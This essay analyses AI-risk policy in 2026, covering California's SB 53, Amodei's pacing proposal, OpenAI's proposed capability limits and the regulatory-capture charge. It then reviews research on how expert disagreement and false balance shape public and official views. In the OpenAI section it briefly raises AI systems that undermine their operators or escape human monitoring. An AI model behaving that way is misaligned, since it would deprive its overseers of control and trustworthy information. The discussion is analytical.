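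Newsom made the dispute less urgent without settling it. He replaced a bill in the middle row of the threshold table with one in the top row, whose burden was light enough for people on both sides to accept. The new law also produces information that is useful whichever side is right. But the test also includes how much risk a law removes, and one that mostly requires companies to publish their plans may remove very little. No one could have expected it to stop the break-ins of summer 2026, since it doesn't block any model from being trained or released.

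Newsom's main objection to the first bill also applies to SB 53. He had warned that small models might be equally dangerous, but SB 53 still selects models by the computation used to train them, and its revenue test exempts small developers from the fullest duties. SB 53 also has no trigger. Its yearly review produces recommendations, which the legislature can ignore even if evaluators find something alarming.

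### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of the two best-known AI companies asked for stricter rules than California's. Amodei proposed federal legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of frontier AI development. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

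Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. The government could block releases or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one.

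The assessments, tests and evaluators are good candidates for the top row because they would cost companies money but delay them little, and would produce evidence that both sides say they lack. The waiting period is harder to place. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty.

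If that automation would add just 1% to world output, a four-month delay would cost nearly $400 billion. With *L* at $8,000 trillion, the sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.12%, should accept the delay if it removes at least 4% of that risk. The worried expert, who puts it at 20%, should accept the delay if it removes about 0.02%. If automation would add 10% to world output, the delay would have to remove at least 40% of the risk to satisfy the sceptic, and few people could believe that four months would achieve so much. The sceptic's decision therefore depends on how much good AI would do in those four months and on what researchers would do with the time. Lifland, who is far more worried than Amodei, supports the waiting period but thinks it is much too short. He would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown.

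A waiting period is easy to reverse, and an agency could lengthen it if evaluators found something alarming. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Lifland calculates that applying this version throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the automation of research by about two weeks.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different plan the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could pass each limit only by showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. This is a triggered commitment that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

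For a yardstick they favour perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

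A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Outsiders could check this score if everyone used the same secret text. But the risk also depends on whether a system tends to undermine its operators and on what they give it access to, and perplexity measures neither. Altman and Brockman themselves say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't show.

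Their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Christiano and LeCun could both sign it today because it does not yet commit anyone to anything specific. It could become a serious proposal once it sets a numerical limit and says who would check compliance.

### Whether the proposals are regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb "fixed costs" that the makers of many small custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports him if a rule covers every company, because a $20 million compliance bill would be 0.04% of revenue for a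 company with $50 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million.

The charge therefore depends largely on whom the law covers. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported Sacks's complaint that a draft bill defined frontier models as those above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and would eventually cover many start-ups. He also conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. Raising the threshold would address his complaint, but it would leave out the smaller models that worried Newsom. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates share Newsom's concern, especially about models people can download and modify. Legislators can't fully satisfy both objections, but they could exempt small developers from fixed costs and still require tests for models of any size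 that showed a dangerous capability.

Some of Amodei's terms would be odd for a company seeking regulatory capture, since incumbents usually want the reverse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. He thinks the public should question whether the industry ought to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

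Anthropic's interest is a reason to have somebody else write the thresholds, but it doesn't show that embedded evaluators are a bad idea. Karpf's worry about self-policing is an argument for them. So far Congress has not had to choose. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. If legislators take up the plan, they could charge the largest companies a fee to pay for testing smaller developers' models. Anthropic's response to the fee would be better evidence about its motives than anything its critics or chief executive have written.

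## How people change their minds when experts disagree

Legislators still have to pass a law that takes effect only after a trigger, and they and their voters have heard Hinton and Huang contradict each other. Most people have been in this situation before. Nagler, Vogel and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American adults in April 2020 for *Public perceptions of conflicting information surrounding COVID-19* (2020), and nearly 75% reported recently hearing conflicting information about the disease. Respondents noticed more disagreement among politicians than among health experts.

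Experiments can show how disagreement among experts affects people's beliefs and their support for a policy. Few of these experiments concern AI, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, insurance and climate change.

### Vague agreement and precise conflict

Two advisers can leave a minister unsure in different ways. They might both put the chance of a catastrophe between 1% and 20%, or one might say 1% and the other 20%. Psychologists call the first case *imprecision* or *ambiguity* and the second *conflict*, though the lowest and highest figures are the same in both.

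In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999), people generally preferred two vague sources who agreed to two equally believable sources who contradicted each other. But when the outcome was bad, their preferences split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was likely, they preferred the conflicting sources, perhaps because the conflict left room to hope that the optimist was right. They considered the conflicting sources less credible whether the outcome was good or bad. For AI catastrophe, Smithson's results suggest that public disagreement among experts will damage trust in them more reliably than it will put people off their advice.

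Smithson later helped to measure the effect more precisely in *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025), in which 100 British and American adults read advice from two bloggers about a new medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. Some participants read that both bloggers put the chance of success at 30% to 70%, while others read that one put it at 30% and the other at 70%. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when they agreed and 24 when they disagreed. In each scenario the difference was about 0.8 in Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

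A respected profession made up for much of the credibility that sources lost by contradicting each other. In a second experiment, with 195 people, doctors who contradicted each other scored 51 for credibility, about the same as sources who agreed but had no stated profession. And 36% of participants rated conflicting sources at least as credible as agreeing ones.

*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, reported a partly contrary result. Participants treated conflict and ambiguity alike when they weighed either against a certain but smaller reward. They strongly avoided conflict only when they chose between a conflicting and an ambiguous option. Ministers rarely get that choice, so laboratory comparisons may exaggerate the problem. However, participants in Zhu's first group each saw only one kind of advice and still disliked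 conflict more, perhaps because people are more willing to give up on bloggers.

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, asked 130 students how far the sea would rise at southern California's ports over 50 years. Each student saw three pairs of expert forecasts: one of 10 inches and one of 40, two with the same range of 10 to 40, and two with different ranges, 10 to 25 and 25 to 40. The students' best guess was about 25 inches for all three pairs. On a seven-point scale, their confidence averaged 4.28 when the experts gave the same range and 3.78 when they gave conflicting figures, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation.

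In a second study, with 937 people, that gap shrank to about a tenth of a standard deviation, but this time conflict also affected people's best guess. It was 3.7 inches below the midpoint of the forecasts when the experts conflicted and 2.2 inches below when they gave the same range, so people seem to have leaned towards the milder forecast. If people do the same with AI, they would worry less when experts publicly disagree over whether the risk is 0% or 20% than when experts jointly say it is somewhere in between.

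Participants in the second study rated overlapping ranges much as they rated agreement, and ranges with a gap between them much as they rated conflict. There is a gap between Huang's estimate of 0% and Hinton's of 10% to 20%.

### Insurers under the same test

Expert disagreement also affects people who price risks for a living. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more still when the uncertainty came from disagreement among experts rather than imprecision.

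A study of 80 American insurers did not clearly replicate the second result. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) asked them to price cover against a flood, a hurricane or a house fire that would cost $100,000, using probabilities from two modelling firms. In some cases both firms gave 1%, in others both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in others one gave 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, average premiums for a one-year contract were 25% higher when both firms gave the range and 30% higher when their figures conflicted.

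Part of this increase would occur even if insurers were indifferent to ambiguity. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who simply used the midpoint would charge 25% more than at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but their published correction puts the expected loss at $1,125 when it should be $1,250. The medians are better evidence that insurers dislike ambiguity, because they rose by 50% to 92.5%.

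Overall, the premiums insurers charged under conflict and under imprecision differed by only 4.5%, which chance could easily explain. They charged somewhat more under conflict for floods and hurricanes, but neither difference was statistically significant. For fires they charged 8% less under conflict, a difference that was barely significant. Professionals clearly charge more for uncertainty, but it is doubtful that they charge even more when the uncertainty comes from experts disagreeing.

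### How people explain a dispute

How people change their minds depends a lot on why they think the experts disagree. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, showed 605 Americans a real scientific dispute about dark matter, marijuana or sea-level rise, and asked them to rate 30 possible causes. The causes fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the complexity of the subject. In earlier research that the paper reviews, Americans with more education or cognitive ability tended to blame complexity and bias, while others were more likely to blame incompetence. German participants suspected self-interest more when one of the scientists worked in industry and the other at a university.

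People have a reason to trust experts less if they blame a disagreement on incompetence or self-interest rather than on the difficulty of the subject. Cabantous and colleagues saw this among the insurers. When the two firms agreed about house fires, 58% of insurers thought both had done their work very well, but only 20% thought so when the firms gave conflicting figures. The share who thought at least one firm had done poor work rose from 15% to 44%. For hurricanes, conflict did not significantly change what insurers thought of the firms.

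Cabantous and colleagues point out that insurers have long records of house fires, so insurers expect two competent firms to reach the same estimate of the risk. Hurricanes leave more room for honest disagreement. People who assume that experts should be able to calculate AI risk the way they calculate fire risk will probably take the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun as a sign that one of them is incompetent or dishonest.

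People can also distrust scientists before they settle on an explanation for why the scientists disagree. In earlier work by Johnson and Dieckmann, people who doubted scientists' credibility rated every explanation as more likely, including the complexity of the subject. Dieckmann and Johnson conclude that attitudes and worldviews shape these explanations more than knowledge does. Telling a suspicious audience that the subject is complicated may therefore do little to restore trust.

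### When the dissenter lacks expertise or has something to gain

Audiences could protect themselves by discounting dissenters who don't know the subject or who have a stake in disagreeing. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. Participants read 16 short news items, each with a real scientific claim on an uncontroversial subject, such as how high a bird flies on moonlit nights. In every item, another professor called the findings debatable. The researchers varied whether this professor worked in the relevant field and whether they had a vested interest, such as a rival theory or a job with a company that the finding would hurt.

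The experiment ran three times, with 105 students, 110 people recruited online in 22 countries, and 105 Australians. Only the Australians rated their trust in the dissenter. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 5.5 for dissenters in the relevant field and 3.4 for those outside it (*d* = 0.93). A vested interest lowered average trust from 5.0 to 4.0 (*d* = 0.40).

Belief in the claim itself changed much less. Among the Australians, it was 6.4 when the dissenter had relevant expertise and 6.8 when they did not (*d* = 0.24). The effect sizes for the other two groups were 0.32 and 0.14. A vested interest had a small effect on the students' beliefs (*d* = 0.21) and no significant overall effect on the other groups' beliefs. So the Australians trusted a dissenter with something to gain noticeably less, but that dissenter's objection lowered their belief in the claim about as much as an objection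 from someone with nothing to gain.

The experiment's design may explain some of this. Participants were better at spotting whether the dissenter had relevant expertise than whether they had a vested interest, and having a rival theory is a mild kind of interest. Every version also included a dissenter, so the experiment can't show how much the objections reduced belief overall. But if the result carries over to AI, newspapers that mention Huang's interest in selling chips will make readers trust him less without making them much more worried. Pointing out that a speaker is talking outside their field would probably change readers' views more.

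### Perceived dissent and support for policy

Lost trust matters most to a government if it also weakens support for its policies. In 2014 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen published a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans, in which even a modest amount of dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy.

The insurers did roughly the opposite, since higher premiums are a form of precaution. The difference may arise because an insurer has to quote some price and can protect itself by quoting a high one, while an unsure voter can leave the law as it is.

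If dissent reduces support, announcing agreement might increase it. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues called perceived scientific agreement a "gateway belief". In their model, people who learn that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming become more certain of it themselves, then worry more, and then support action. In their experiment, telling Americans about this agreement considerably raised their estimates of how many scientists agree.

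Dan Kahan of Yale reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argued that the original statistical model had obscured this. His objection is serious. People who think scientists agree may well support action more, but that correlation doesn't show that convincing people that scientists agree increases their support.

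In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a much larger test, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message corrected misperceptions of how far scientists agree (*d* = 0.47). Its effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were smaller (*d* = 0.06 to 0.10), and it did not directly increase support for public action. An average person who read the message would rank at about the 68th percentile of the control group for perceived agreement, but only at the 52nd to 54th for belief.

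The message costs almost nothing, and it worked better on people who hadn't seen it before, including some who distrust climate scientists. Even a small effect can be worthwhile across a whole population. But Kahan seems to have been right that the message does little to increase support for policy, at least after a single reading.

Researchers disagree about the size of the risk from AI, so a government could not copy the climate message. It could truthfully say that most surveyed experts think there is a small but real chance of disaster. That would be newer to most people than the climate figure, so it might affect them more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

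### Experiments on AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal test that comes closest to showing people both sides of the argument. Members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven texts (ten arguments and a control), rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. About 570 people took part, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*.

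AI Impacts first showed participants each argument with counterarguments underneath. Participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, and those who lowered them often called the argument fairly compelling. When the team removed the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. A comment published with the results called the reversal embarrassing for humans and suggested adding a reply to each counterargument.

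One of the organisers called the exercise a "casual little survey", and it has several weaknesses. The team removed the counterarguments in later rounds instead of assigning them at random within a round, so the rounds may have differed in other ways too. The answer format (text box, slider or buttons) also affected people's estimates. Participants weren't told which experts held the arguments they read, so the test can't show how they would react to Hinton and LeCun in person.

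At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

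The median overstates the change because people chose from bands up to 20 percentage points wide, and the median answer moved up by one band. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of people gave the same answer twice. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 57% of them had started at 40% or above. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper. The contrast with the AI Impacts test is still interesting, because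 here people heard counterarguments and became more worried. That might be because Soares answered the counterarguments, or because the audience had come to hear him.

The best-designed experiments address a different question: whether talk of extinction makes people forget about present problems, as Mitchell feared when Hinton spoke out. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained very concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation even after reading about doomsday.

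That answers Mitchell on individual opinion. It doesn't show whether extinction crowds out other subjects in newspapers or on a legislature's timetable, where limited space means that attention to one subject comes at the expense of another. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also argue that nearby harms move people more, after testing messages on 1,063 respondents. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which have to choose a single message and so care about a different question, which message moves people more.

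None of these experiments varied how divided the experts appeared to be, and no published experiment on AI seems to have done so. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell one group that experts put the risk between 0% and 20%, tell another that half of the experts say 0% and half say 20%, and give a third no expert opinion. They would then ask all three groups how large they think the risk is, how much they trust the experts, and whether they support a particular law.

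The sample would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people. If the true effect is 0.1, about the size Benjamin and Budescu's larger study found for confidence, each group needs nearly 1,600 people. The Harvard survey would have been far too small even with a control group.

### How a careful reasoner would respond

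Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two equally capable people with the same evidence reach different answers. In David Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

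Adam Elga turned this into a general rule, the *equal weight view*. Before working on a problem, you estimate how likely you are to be right if you and the other person disagree. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. If you considered the other person your equal beforehand, it should be 50%, however convincing your own reasoning now feels.

Thomas Kelly objects that this rule ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even though only one of them reasoned well. Kelly thinks that person is entitled to move less. That seems right, but it is little use to people who can't tell which of the two they are, and even less to an official who can't judge either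 person's reasoning.

Elga himself limits the rule, arguing that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither has good reason to count the other as an equal on the subject. Hinton and LeCun are in a similar position, because they also disagree about what current models understand and how quickly progress will come. This may be why most of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration would not change their estimates if leading alignment researchers changed theirs. But the same reasoning gives anyone a convenient excuse to dismiss opponents they think are wrong often enough.

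Christensen's stricter requirement is more useful to officials. He argues that you must judge how reliable the other person is without relying on the reasoning under dispute. An official breaks this rule by thinking that Bengio must be biased because extinction is an absurd idea, or that LeCun must be biased because the danger is obvious. Dieckmann and Johnson's results suggest that many people reason this way, explaining a dispute in the way that suits their existing attitudes.

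By this standard, it is sensible to lose some trust in experts who conflict. Suppose you think each of two experts has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the other, and they then give incompatible answers. Beforehand, the chance that only the first was right was 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The chance that only the second was right was also 16%, and the chance that both were wrong was 4%. If two wrong experts would always give different answers, the chance of a conflict was the sum of these, 36%. Your trust in each expert should therefore fall from 80% to 16/36, or about 44%.

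Disagreement between experts doesn't show that the danger is small. If one expert puts the risk at 0.12% and the other at 20%, and you give each a 44% chance of being right, the risk is still about 9%, even if you assume there is no danger when both are wrong. Someone who loses faith in both experts because they disagree, and so stops worrying, has made a mistake. It is also a mistake to give a dissenter's objection the same weight as before after learning that the dissenter has a vested interest.

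The AI Impacts results are harder to judge. It may be reasonable for people's estimates to fall after they read an argument for AI risk with its rebuttals, even if they found the argument compelling. If they expected a stronger case, a fairly good argument is a reason to worry less. Under the standard Bayesian account, careful reasoners can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* proves that they sometimes can if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how to respond to it. Most arguments about superintelligence are ambiguous in this sense, so a predictable shift in opinion does not by itself show that people are reasoning badly.

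### Whether officials react differently

Officials have advisers, time to read and a duty to explain themselves, so results from students and online volunteers may not apply to them. There is little direct evidence on officials. The insurers are the nearest comparison among professionals. They were more cautious when probabilities were uncertain, though not clearly more averse to conflict among experts. But they were pricing a familiar kind of contract, and ministers have no similar routine for regulating AI.

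Research on politicians mostly concerns how they respond to evidence, not to disagreement among experts. In 2019 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues reported experiments with 954 Danish politicians, whose existing attitudes affected how they interpreted information about public services. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. If politicians respond the same way to evidence about AI, giving a committee more material on the experts' dispute could leave it more divided.

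Brazilian mayors were more responsive to evidence in a 2021 study by Jonas Hjort and colleagues. They were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs in response, and gave more weight to larger studies. Telling mayors that reminder letters help to collect taxes made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. However, the letters were cheap, and the mayors had less reason to hold strong views about them beforehand. AI regulation is becoming more like the disputes that divided the Danish politicians.

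A government could test its own officials before relying on either result. It couldn't find 1,600 officials for each group, but it could give each official several cases, as Cabantous and colleagues did with 80 insurers. Each official would read briefings on different technologies, some in which the experts agreed on a range and others in which they contradicted each other, and then decide how much to spend on precautions.

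## False balance in reporting on expert disagreement

Voters and legislators often first hear about a dispute among experts from a news report or a hearing that gives each side one speaker. This format looks the same whether the field is split evenly or 99 to 1. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), the psychologist David Rapp points out that if 99 doctors said you needed surgery and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99. A report that interviewed one doctor from each side would not show that 98 others also recommended surgery.

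*False balance* means presenting opposing views as equally supported when the experts or the evidence are not evenly divided. It usually comes from an attempt to be fair. A reporter who lacks the time or training to check a technical claim can still quote someone who rejects it.

### From climate coverage to the BBC

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined a random sample of 636 news articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed the cause, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural variation. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to what scientists thought.

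Giving each side one speaker also rewards anyone who can supply a speaker. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, by oil companies and trade associations to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. The planners would have judged its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

The study also found that 78% of articles on how to respond to global warming gave equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones, and it counted this as bias too. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is sound. Climate scientists can establish that humans are warming the planet, but whether the response should be voluntary also depends on costs and on how much people value freedom. Likewise,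 a survey of AI risk estimates can't show that coverage of a debate about licensing is falsely balanced.

The geneticist Steve Jones assessed science programmes for the BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). He praised most of them but thought producers sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". One of his examples was the scare over claims that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism. He cites a survey in which most people, at the height of the scare, assumed that both sides had equal evidence because the media gave them equal time.

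Jones also criticised a radio item on genetically modified potatoes. It began with a researcher in a field, then moved to a studio where a campaigner made several claims Jones considered wrong, with no scientist present to answer them. He compared such pairings to a discussion between a centre-forward and an opera critic. He suggested that one of the scientists who worry about genes crossing between species would have been a better opponent.

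The Trust told programme makers to avoid false balance without excluding critics. Three years later, Jones said the BBC was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*).

Jones is less convincing when he says that complaints from both sides about climate programmes show "a measure of impartiality". He notes that many came from an organised campaign. A minister can't conclude that an AI policy is fair just because both camps attack it.

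### What the experiments found

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly gave 327 people one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two each presented only one side, and the fourth was on an unrelated topic. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

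That result doesn't show whether readers would have resisted the impression if they had known how many experts held each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed each of 393 Americans one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a real panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

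| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

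For the first two statements, people who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For the last two, the comments made little difference. Quoting one speaker from each side therefore seems to mislead people mainly when the experts mostly agree.

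The effects were modest. When Koehler asked how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no statistically significant effect of this kind, perhaps because the question kept people's attention on the count. In a related study, participants estimated the overall scores of ten films from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews. Reading excerpts from the best and worst reviews narrowed the average gap between acclaimed and mediocre films by about one point out of 100. In a later version, participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the scores, and the gap narrowed by four to five points. A televised clash between Hinton and LeCun would hold people's attention far better than a table of survey results, so its effect might be larger.

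Other research Koehler reviews has less consistent findings. In one experiment, adding comments from a dissenting expert did not reliably change readers' views of how certain the science was.

Stating the numbers still helps. Imundo and Rapp (2021) found in three experiments that reading a climate contrarian lowered people's estimates of agreement among experts, even when a mainstream view appeared alongside and whether or not the contrarian had expertise. The drop disappeared if participants then read a *weight-of-evidence statement*, a sentence giving the number of experts or amount of evidence on each side. This is compatible with Koehler's result, because he compared people who saw both the count and the comments with people who saw only the count. The comments can therefore weaken such a statement without cancelling it.

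### Three claims about AI

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of biased sentences, restricts false balance to cases with "a clear consensus or evidence favoring one side". Nobody can say whether coverage of "AI risk" meets that condition, because the phrase doesn't state a claim that experts could accept or reject. Coverage of more specific claims meets it in some cases but not in others.

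| Claim | Nearest survey evidence | Effect of one speaker per side |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | Medians of 5% and 10% among AI authors in 2023, for extinction or similar disempowerment | Overstates support for the claim |
| The risk is too small to matter | 43% in Field's survey said catastrophic risks are overstated | Roughly fair, though it may favour the dismissive side |
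| Catastrophic risk deserves researchers' attention | 77% in Field's survey said technical researchers should be concerned | Overstates opposition to the claim |

Most of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey reject the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone, if "likely" means a better than even chance. Hinton and Coxon also reject it, judging by their own estimates. A programme that invites Hinton to argue for this claim misrepresents him. If it invites someone who does believe the claim, it gives that view much more prominence than it has in the surveys.

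It is harder to say how many experts think the risk is too small to matter. Anyone who thinks so would presumably also say that the risk is overstated, as 43% of Field's respondents did. But some of that 43% also wanted researchers to be concerned about the risk, so the share who think it is too small to matter is probably lower. "Too small to matter" is also partly a value judgement. A one-on-one debate is reasonable here if the presenter says which part of the question each speaker is answering.

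In Field's survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, but a one-on-one debate suggests that only 50% do. That is a smaller distortion than in Koehler's carbon tax example, where the true figure was 93%. The 77% is also much less reliable, because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. In principle, the share among everyone he contacted could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

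Someone who knew only of the exchange between Hinton and Huang in September and October might wrongly think the field was split between Huang's 0% and Hinton's 10% to 20%. At least half of the 2023 respondents gave 5% or more, so at most half can have shared Huang's view.

Even a large majority of experts would be weaker evidence on AI risk than on climate change, where measurements support the majority view. *A dangerous balancing act* argues that reporters should weight each side by the evidence, because the number of supporters doesn't settle a scientific question. A reporter can truthfully write that most surveyed researchers think extinction by AI is unlikely, but not that science has shown it to be unlikely.

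### When a list of experts looks like a consensus

The opposite error is *false consensus*, making a divided field look united by quoting only one side. On 10 September 2026, Zeteo published warnings from nine AI researchers and executives, and none from dissenters, under a headline saying that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon". The statements are real, but they agree with each other less than the headline implies. One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know what probability he gave to literal extinction.

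The nine were not independent either. At least four worked at Anthropic or, in Coxon's case, had just left. Hubinger and Wang were responding to Coxon's posts, and Wolfe was responding to Hubinger's. Readers are unlikely to allow for this. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which people were equally confident in a conclusion whether or not its sources were independent.

People also generalise from examples they know someone has picked. Koehler describes a study in which participants saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They knew the interviewers had chosen him for his unusual cruelty, but they didn't allow for this enough and took him as typical of guards. An article may mislead readers in the same way even if its headline makes clear that it features nine people who are worried.

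Nine is also a very small number compared with the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts wrote to for its 2023 survey. If only 1% of them held some view, an editor would still have about 200 people to choose from. The editor could just as easily compile the opposite list, starting with LeCun, Huang and Jordan. Another candidate is Andrew Ng, who told a Las Vegas conference that many fears about AI were overstated, according to The Current's August article *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*.

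A single accurate sentence may not prevent the error. Veiga wrote in a 14 September Associated Press article that there was no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. But the article described warnings from four AI experts (Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Amodei and Coxon) and named no sceptical researcher. It gave no survey figures, so readers could not tell whether "no consensus" meant an even split or a few holdouts.

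### Who should sit on the panel

A hearing with one witness per side has the same flaw as a one-on-one interview. A committee could instead allocate seats in proportion to expert opinion, but it would first have to choose which claim to divide the experts on. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, so people with that view would get three of four seats. If the claim were that extinction is likely, the same people might fill seats on both sides. The survey figures are also too uncertain to support precise quotas.

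Giving each side seats in proportion to its expert support may not correct the audience's impression. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television discussion about vaccinating against an invented disease. Some saw three supporters of vaccination and three deniers, while others saw five supporters and one denier. The deniers made people less willing to get vaccinated in both cases, and there was no clear evidence that outnumbering them reduced this effect. Most participants had noticed the numbers, since about four in five of those asked could recall exactly how many people were on each side.

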